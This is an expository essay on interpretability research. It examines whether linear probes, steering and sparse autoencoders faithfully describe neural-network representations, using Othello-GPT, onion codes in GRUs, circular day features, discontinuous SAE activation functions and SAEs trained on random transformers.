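In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The training data listed only the square of each move, not the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

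Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, the MLP was barely better than the linear probe, so it could not compute the board by itself from traces of the moves. Training had evidently made the board much easier for the MLP to extract, though apparently not for a linear probe.

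Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They picked a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output for that square changed to the other colour, then repeated this in the later layers. If the network relied on this information, its top predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the network had a causally relevant and essentially nonlinear representation of the board.

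Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels but never got above about 75% with the original ones, on which the MLP reached 98.7%. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector for the chosen square at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the 0.12 for the gradient method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear code under the relative labels, even in a one-layer version of the network.

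Converting "mine" and "yours" to black and white requires the product from the two-bit example. Let a be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when a·t = +1 and white when a·t = −1. An MLP can compute this product, but a linear probe cannot. This also explains the 75% figure. Roughly 53% of squares are empty, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

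The MLP probe succeeded by combining two things the network stored, and its output was whether a disc was black. The network had no need to compute this, because legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, whatever their colour. When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable.

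Neither of the original safeguards could have revealed this. The comparison with an untrained network showed that training mattered, but not which variable the network had learned. The interventions couldn't separate the variables because turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours", or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is.

Relabelling is also risky, because almost any nonlinear code becomes linear if we rename the variable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. A better probe score is therefore not enough to justify a new label. In Othello-GPT, the labels "mine" and "yours" have some further support, because certain attention heads attend only to the current player's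 moves and others only to the opponent's, which is what a network would need to track those categories.

Even with the right labels, the board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where linear probes could decode the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough once few squares are empty, although changing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in these positions.

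### Onion codes

The nonlinearity in Othello-GPT disappeared when the labels changed. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a case where nonlinearity seems to be real. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 state dimensions, repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

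After the last token, the state vector must hold the whole sequence. On the linear hypothesis, each position in the sequence has its own *linear subspace*, a set of directions that store that position's token and nothing else. Csordás and colleagues searched for such subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state so that some of the rotated coordinates correspond to each position. To test the result, they picked a random set of positions, each with a 50% chance of selection, and replaced the coordinates of those positions with the ones from another sequence. If the hypothesis holds, the network should then repeat the original sequence with only the tokens at those positions changed. They ran a similar test for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring tokens, but changed only one token at a time. The table shows how often each intervention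 produced the predicted sequence:

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both linear hypotheses failed on the smallest networks. In those networks, the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each token entered with a smaller weight than the one before. The direction of a token's vector encoded which symbol it was, and the vector's size encoded the token's position. When the network started repeating the sequence, the largest vector dominated the output, so the network produced the first token. It then received that token back as input and subtracted its vector, which left the second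 token's vector as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

The output of the two-bit network, y = 2a + b, is a small example of an onion representation. The sign of y gives a. But b is +1 when y is 3 or −1, and −1 when y is 1 or −3, so no single threshold on y can recover it. Once a is known, subtracting 2a from y leaves b.

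To test the onion hypothesis, the team replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. This worked 87% of the time for networks with 64 dimensions. When they fixed two of the scaling parameters instead of learning them, it worked only 21% of the time.

A linear probe failed to read the code in these networks, and so did a more flexible MLP probe that predicted all positions at once. A probe designed to peel off tokens one by one was 98% accurate. Success depended on whether the probe performed the right operation, which is one reason to choose a probe based on the network's architecture.

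The onion intervention also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks (bottom row of the table), even though these had a separate linear subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention's learned scaling can imitate the way the larger networks' gates close. The success of such a flexible tool is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks depends equally on the failure of the linear alternatives.

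It isn't clear how far this result extends. Representing every combination of token and position separately would take roughly 300 directions, a lot for a 64-dimensional state, while an onion needs only 30. Larger GRUs had more room and used linear subspaces. Language models must also fit very many features into a limited activation, so they may face similar pressure, but Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. Onions also suit only tasks that process a sequence in a fixed order, because the network must remove the outer layers before it can read an inner one.

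An onion is a sum of scaled token vectors, so it is nonlinear only in how the network decodes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this distinction in general terms. A feature has a *linear representation* if it adds a vector along its own direction to the activation, and it is *linearly accessible* if a linear function can recover it. The paper proves a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve on linearly represented features. A rule that allows only linear probes assumes linear accessibility, the stronger of the two conditions.

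### Circles for days and months

Some features need more than one direction but can still be encoded linearly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week lay in order around a circle in some groups, and the months did in others.

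For day number d, the position on such a circle is

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A single coordinate cannot identify the day, because the cosine is the same for day 1 and day 6. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible, since each makes sense alone. The circle of days scored high on their approximate measures of irreducibility. These measures give only a degree, and they depend on the feature's statistics, not on how the model uses it.

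They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They trained a linear map from the activation to a circle, moved the point on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. GPT-2 also had the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

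Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles are nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. A linear probe with two outputs finds the circle, and they used such a probe for their interventions. Individual days are linearly accessible too, since a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) defends the linear view on these grounds, and distinguishes the curved set of all days from a particular day such as Monday. A search for a single direction along which the day number increases will miss the circle because it is limited to one direction, not because it is linear. In the small GRUs, by contrast, no linear subspace holds the second token alone.

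### Curved representations in language models

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all concepts have linear representations, and the weak version is that some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, though its version also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. These judgments depend on which version is meant. Circular representations show that not every feature is one-dimensional, but refuting the claim that every network gives each variable its own linear subspace takes a different counterexample, such as onion representations.

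*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the narrower claim that no nonlinear representation is known to realise a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The paper cites the onion codes, but those come from small GRUs. It counts the circles as linear features with several dimensions.

The strongest challenge from 2026 is the work on *concept manifolds*, curves or surfaces that the activations for related concepts seem to follow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved arrangements for many concepts in language models and says the linear representation hypothesis does not cover them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether the curvature affects the model's behavior. They averaged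 Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day, month, letter or age, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's preferred answer through Tuesday and Wednesday, while steering along straight lines made probability jump between days that were not neighbours. Across the four tasks, steering along the curve kept outputs on average 2.8 times closer to those the model normally produces than straight-line steering did. This is good evidence that straight-line steering takes the model through unnatural states. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted each curve inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, so a linear tool could still isolate the region that contains the curve, and the result is therefore stronger evidence against single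 directions than against linear subspaces.

It is also unclear whether the model represents the whole curve. The data contain only seven averages, one for each day, and the fitting procedure fills in everything between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that moving along the curve at layer 28, near the end of the same model, changed the outputs smoothly. At layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.

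Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would naturally fall between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar-sized shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so this may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, and it is uncertain how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model naturally occupies.

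The model also doesn't seem to calculate by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 (August) as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. Inserting the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting the activation from a question about months could likewise make an addition prompt produce 14. At the last token, the sum appears around layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

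This undercuts the idea that the model computes with the circle itself, but it doesn't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day named in the question and so changed one input to the sum. Feucht and colleagues also found the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer in eight-dimensional linear subspaces, and swapping the contents of these subspaces changed the output as predicted in more than 95% of cases. For this task at least, the causal variables fit the claim by Geiger and colleagues, even though the months are arranged along a curve.

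*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a result that fits the linear picture less well. It studies how language models represent the parameters μ and σ of a distribution, and finds that the best probe direction for μ rotates as μ changes. A second dimension is enough to account for this rotation. But combining the curve for μ with the curve for σ did not reproduce the activations for other pairs of values, possibly because the two parameters interact nonlinearly. If so, it may be impossible to give each parameter its own subspace. These representations are therefore a promising place to look for a counterexample, but the geometric mismatch does not establish that the model uses a nonlinear variable.

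These results therefore don't refute the claim by Geiger and colleagues, but the claim is weaker evidence for linearity than it sounds. They point out that the work that located causal variables in language models assumed linear maps would be enough to find them. Such searches would rarely find a nonlinear variable even if there were many. Nonlinear alignment maps could widen the search, but a sufficiently flexible map may find an algorithm that the network does not run.

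## Can a discontinuous activation function create false features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the assumption that features lie along directions, but they use a nonlinear function to determine which features are present. In most recent SAEs this function is discontinuous, so a tiny change in its input can make its output jump. The linear maps, ReLUs and softmaxes of a standard transformer are all continuous. An SAE could therefore show a sharp distinction where the network makes only a gradual one.

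### Encoding and decoding

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of latent values f, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = σ(z)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum zᵢ, called the pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most of these sums to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction dᵢ (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results.

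*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The SAEs used the ReLU as σ and were trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values. The penalty makes the code sparse, but it also makes active latents too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this *shrinkage* with a single latent whose correct value is 1. If the latent's value is f and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2.

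The ReLU also lets weak interference through. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a strong feature slightly raises the pre-activations of others. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives but subtracts the same amount from every true value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this trade-off with the JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold θ and the input itself above it. TopK, the main alternative, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The table shows each function's output for four invented pre-activations, one of which, 0.3, is interference.

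| Activation function | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAEs with hard thresholds do well on the usual measures. Gated SAEs, which are equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs when their two encoder parts share weights, needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable reconstructions. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs are still common. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them for Qwen3 models, partly because the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

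JumpReLU SAEs usually replace the L1 penalty with a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its value. In the simplest case, with one latent of unit length and pre-activation z, leaving the latent off adds z² to the loss and turning it on adds λ, so the best threshold is √λ. A pre-activation of 0.7 therefore counts as active if λ = 0.25 but not if λ = 1. The researcher chooses λ, and the training loss does not depend on the network's later layers, so the exact boundary between "present" and "absent" comes from the SAE. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalises this result by deriving JumpReLU and TopK as single steps of a method that minimises reconstruction error with a penalty on the number of active latents.

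### What the jump adds

The paper on Gated SAEs raises the concern that these SAEs may be more expressive than the model they explain, which "lacks discontinuities such as step functions". Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no evidence of harm on held-out activations or in human ratings of the latents, but they acknowledge that neither check tests whether the latents are meaningful causal variables in the model's computation.

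A continuous network can come very close to a jump. Consider the function

J(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θk[ReLU(z − θ + 1/k) − ReLU(z − θ)]

Below θ − 1/k, every ReLU is zero, so J(z) = 0. Above θ, the bracket equals 1/k, so J(z) = (z − θ) + θ = z. J therefore matches the JumpReLU except in a band of width 1/k just below the threshold, where it climbs from 0 to θ. With θ = 1 and k = 100, J(0.995) = 0.5, while the JumpReLU gives 0.

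Two ReLU units can compute J, but in this example their output weights are 100 and −99, and a band one tenth as wide needs weights about ten times as large. For any finite set of activations with no pre-activation exactly on the threshold, some k makes the two functions agree on the whole set. The SAE and the network thus differ in how steep a function each one uses, and the difference matters only for activations that fall in the band.

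The jump also doesn't let a latent fire on a set of inputs that a ReLU latent couldn't. A JumpReLU latent is active when its weighted sum exceeds θ, and a ReLU latent with its bias lowered by θ is active on exactly the same inputs, as the second and third rows of the table show. Only the reported magnitudes differ. A single JumpReLU latent therefore can't detect a product such as ab unless a ReLU latent could too. The jump can introduce a narrower error by making a graded quantity look like one that the network treats as either present or absent.

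TopK is different because each latent's output depends on the other latents. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have pre-activations of 0.90 and 0.89. If the second rises to 0.91, the first latent's output drops to zero, although its pre-activation hasn't changed. Attention scores also compete, but smoothly, and between token positions instead of features. A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest pre-activations across a whole training batch, so a latent's value can depend on unrelated texts, which the network never compares. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that researchers remove this dependence after training by converting the SAE to a JumpReLU with one global threshold.

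Hard thresholds may still influence which directions an SAE learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and corrected only the magnitudes of its latents. This closed only a small part of the gap with Gated SAEs, so most of the improvement came from directions that reconstruct activations better. That does not show that the network uses those directions.

The jump can also distort later analysis. Integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much one variable affects another, adds up slopes along a path. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has θ = 1 and its pre-activation rises from 0 to 1.5. The latent's value also rises from 0 to 1.5, but its slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrated gradients gives only 0.5 and misses the jump of 1. A researcher could wrongly conclude that whatever raised the pre-activation had little effect.

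### Does the network change at the threshold?

A researcher can test whether a threshold matters to the network by moving an activation across it. The researcher picks a latent and an input on which the latent's pre-activation is slightly below θ, adds the latent's direction to the activation in small steps, runs the remaining layers at each step, and measures how much the output changes. Steps of the same size in random directions, and steps that stay away from the threshold, serve as controls. The researcher should insert the modified activation itself, because the SAE's reconstruction would jump by θ times the latent's direction at the threshold, and a jump in the output might then come only from the SAE.

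If the output changes sharply at θ for many inputs, the threshold probably marks a distinction that the network makes. If the output changes smoothly, or sharply somewhere else, the threshold is only an artifact of the SAE. The researcher should also report how many natural activations lie near θ. Some must lie there, because the training method in *Jumping Ahead* adjusts a threshold only when pre-activations fall in a window around it, 0.001 wide for normalised data. But this window could contain a very small share of the data.

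Trained transformers respond sharply to some gradual changes in their activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations for two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in a straight line, and measured the change in the final layer. For unrelated prompts, the final activation typically stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost constant again. In untrained networks, it changed almost linearly, and the transitions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the MLP switched sign along the way, which suggests that the abrupt change comes from many small nonlinearities acting together.

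So continuity alone is a poor reason to reject sharp features. But these transitions occur between whole prompts, and we have no reason to expect them at an SAE's thresholds.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, come closer to testing individual latents. They rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards the directions of 33 frequently active SAE latents, and found how far they could go before a later layer responded strongly. They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions and summarised the results with an exponent p. If each direction alone needs a push of size 1, an equal mixture needs a push of size

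2^(1/2 − 1/p)

If the model responds only to the overall size of the push, p is 2 and the mixture also needs a push of 1. If each direction has an independent hard threshold, p is infinite and the mixture needs a push of 1.41. The average exponent p was 2.28 for SAE directions, which corresponds to a push of 1.04, and 2.03 for random directions, which corresponds to about 1.005.

The model is therefore somewhat more sensitive to SAE directions than to mixtures of them, which is evidence that these directions matter to its computation. But its response is much closer to having no separate thresholds than to having hard ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions lower the exponent, and in a small network with known features they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which still correspond to only 1.12 to 1.15. They did not test the SAE's own thresholds, and the response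 level at which they stopped was unrelated to θ.

No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of discontinuity on the features an SAE finds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. JumpReLU latents caused slightly more damage, but both functions are discontinuous. Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes differed much more, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a log scale. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) retrained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points. ReLU SAEs found the same features most often, followed by JumpReLU and TopK. This fits the worry about hard thresholds, but the SAEs also differ in how they enforce sparsity. A cleaner experiment would train SAEs with J(z) at several values of k and keep everything else fixed. If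 suspect features became more common as k grew, steepness would be the likely cause.

Some networks are themselves discontinuous. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many small MLPs, called experts, for each token, and typically only the k with the highest scores run. A tiny change in an activation can replace one expert with another, much as TopK replaces one latent with another. But these jumps occur where two experts' scores cross, so they don't justify a threshold that an SAE places elsewhere.

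### Are stronger encoders too strong?

A related concern applies to encoders that take many steps. Given a set of feature directions, *sparse coding* looks for a small set of latents that reconstructs the activation. Iterative methods start with a candidate set, check the reconstruction, adjust the latents and repeat, whereas an SAE's encoder has to find the latents in one step.

Bricken and colleagues chose the one-step encoder partly because it scales to large datasets. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. They argued that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network certainly isn't doing it, while an SAE resembles an MLP layer and should have similar power. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already favoured SAEs as more likely to find only true features, though it reported that they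 were more fragile to train.

The worry is reasonable, but the argument from NP-hardness is weak. NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and, as Bricken and colleagues themselves say, practical methods solve an easier version of the problem or search greedily. The comparison with an MLP layer is also loose, because an MLP layer has a second linear map after its nonlinearity, which can make it more powerful than an SAE's encoder.

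A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose exactly one of three features is present at a time. The first lies along the horizontal axis, the second along the vertical axis and the third along the diagonal between them. If the encoder scores each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, the scores are:

| Activation | Feature present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
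| (2, 0) | First | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | Second | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | Third | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

No threshold on score 3 can pick out the third row. Changing the encoder's weights doesn't help, because (1, 1) is halfway between the other two activations, so any weighted sum there is the average of its values at those two points and cannot be higher than both. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders therefore both fail. TopK with k = 1 succeeds because the correct feature has the highest score in every row. An ordinary MLP layer also succeeds, even though it is continuous, by computing √2[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)], which is 0, 0 and 1.41 in the three rows.

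*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, an encoder with one linear map followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when the codes are recoverable in principle. The paper calls this shortfall the *amortisation gap*. In an experiment on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where the methods also had to learn the feature directions, iterative sparse coding matched the true latent values over 10% better than SAEs did.

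O'Neill and colleagues then trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. One instance of GPT-4o described each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the standard ReLU encoder and an iterative method. They conclude that interpretable features don't require simple encoders, and call it excessive to allow only simple ones given how many rounds of computation produce a transformer's activations.

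The first conclusion follows from their results, but it doesn't answer Bricken and colleagues, whose concern was whether the model can access a feature, not whether people can understand it. An encoder with a hidden layer could score well on this test by computing an intelligible property of the text that the network never computes. The number of rounds that produced an activation doesn't settle this either, because what the network can access depends on its later layers. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, everything after the MLP neurons is linear, apart from normalisation and the final softmax, so even their simple ReLU encoder was more expressive than the part of the network that takes those neurons as input.

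The deeper the model, the more expressive an encoder can be without exceeding it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder with five steps, each of which applies linear maps and keeps the k entries largest in absolute value. A model with twenty layers left has enough depth for five such steps, but it may not have enough width, because each step updates every latent and a large dictionary can have many more latents than an MLP layer has neurons.

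## Do wide sparse dictionaries describe the model or its data?

Each latent in an SAE is simple, but an SAE can have hundreds of thousands of them. Having so many latents is another way for an explainer to be more expressive than the network it explains. A wide dictionary can reconstruct activations well by giving separate latents to many small groups of inputs, even if the network doesn't distinguish those groups.

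### Feature splitting

Suppose an activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes. A dictionary with 20 latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two latents fire on a red square. A dictionary with 100 latents can have one for each combination, so only the "red square" latent fires. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. If the training loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the penalty is 2λ for the narrow dictionary and λ for the wide one. Training therefore favours the combinations when the dictionary has room for them, and ten latents such as "red square" and "red circle" replace the single "red" latent. Bricken and colleagues, who compared SAEs of many widths, called this *feature splitting*.

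The network is the same in both cases, so the split comes from the penalty and the data. With different data, the penalty can favour separate latents instead. For example, if an activation holds three colours and three shapes at once, nine combination latents fire, compared with six separate ones.

Wider dictionaries also split continuous features into narrower ones. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1, n evenly spaced latents cover the circle, and only one latent is active at a time. The largest squared reconstruction error is then sin²(π/n), which is about 0.15 for 8 latents and 0.0015 for 80. The wider dictionary reconstructs the circle better, but it would have the same 80 narrow features even if the network used the circle only to distinguish the seven days of the week.

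In the limit, a wide sparse dictionary has a separate latent for every input. Suppose the activations are all different and have length 1, and each has a latent whose encoder and decoder both point along it. For any activation, its own latent has a pre-activation of exactly 1 and all the others have less, so a threshold just below 1 leaves only that latent active and the reconstruction is perfect. This dictionary only lists the data, and the same construction would work on random vectors. Real SAEs are far from this limit because they train on many millions of activations. But common tokens and phrases recur constantly, and a wide dictionary has room for a latent for each.

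### Features of the activations and features of the network

A standard SAE's training loss depends only on one layer's activations, so training finds features that help compress those activations. The network may compute with different features.

Some structure in the activations comes only from the data. Suppose a network receives a car's position as two coordinates, x and y, and computes 3x + 2y. If all the data come from one winding road, the activations lie along the road, and a wide SAE can assign a latent to each stretch of it. The network doesn't use the road's shape, and it would apply the same formula to a car in a field.

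Even if the network uses the road, it may divide it differently from an SAE. The network's later layers might distinguish 100 stretches, most of them long but some, near a junction, very short. An SAE with 500 latents would divide the road according to where the data are dense, so few of its latents would match the network's divisions.

The colours and shapes are a third case. If the later layers use colour and shape separately, the "red square" latent combines two variables that the network treats as distinct. Adjusting the sparsity penalty can't show which description is right, because the activations are consistent with both. A dictionary that found separate colour and shape features would be no better supported by the activations alone, since the network could still be using the combinations.

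An SAE can also learn directions that the model produces but doesn't use. Suppose a layer approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. Nine of the ten dimensions in the neurons' activations then have no effect, but the objective of an SAE trained on those neurons doesn't favor the one that does. Here the next layer's weights immediately show which direction matters, but they wouldn't in a large layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping sets of neurons. The unused directions would still vary with the inputs of the function they came from, so many would look partly interpretable.

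These constructed examples don't show how often real SAEs go wrong. Defenders of SAEs have also replied that a description in different units can still be a good one. If "red square" and "red circle" both raise the probability of some output, a researcher can add up their effects and learn how red things affect it. On this view, an SAE should translate the network's representations into terms people understand, and it can do that without preserving their original structure.

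If this reply rests only on the information being present, it supports using the raw neurons at least as well, because they contain all of that information with no reconstruction error. The advantage of SAE latents must then be that people can read them. This advantage is real, but it makes readability the main evidence for an SAE, and readability may come from the data rather than the model.

Training the explainer on more than one layer, as researchers do with transcoders, brings in some information about the network's computation, but it doesn't automatically remove the problem. If a layer merely rotates the space that contains the road, the road is still there afterwards, and a transcoder can divide it into the same stretches before and after the layer. Methods that use gradients or weights have more information about the computation, though some have been hard to train.

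### SAEs on random networks

If readable latents are evidence of learned computation, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should have far fewer of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

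| Version | Vectors assigned to tokens | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Initial values, before training | Initial values, before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
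| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, basing each description on texts that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in other examples activated that latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the control on measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance (the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces).

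In the randomised control networks, as in the trained one, a given token starts with the same vector each time it occurs. Each layer only adds to this vector in the residual stream, so a latent can recognise the token several layers later even if every weight is random.

For example, one latent from layer 20 of the fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model fires, in its top examples, on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A researcher who read only the description might think the network represents authority.

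Heap and colleagues expected the trained networks to have more abstract features, and they measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone does not distinguish the trained model from the control, because the control also had high-entropy latents, which fired on many unrelated tokens. The trained model differed in having a group of high-entropy latents that were easy to describe. Average interpretability scores hide this group because they also include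 the many latents for single tokens.

Interpretability scores differed more between trained and random networks for the smaller models. Heap and colleagues connect this to Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Width could be part of the reason. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for the smallest model has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while the SAE for the largest has 262,144. But width can't be the whole explanation, because the trained and random versions of the 1-billion-parameter model scored similarly even with two latents per dimension.

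The best defence of SAEs against these results is that a random network's activations really do have sparse structure, so an SAE that finds it has made no mistake. Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of this. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features z are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. In small experiments with random MLPs, the output was easier to describe sparsely than the input, even when the input was Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it.

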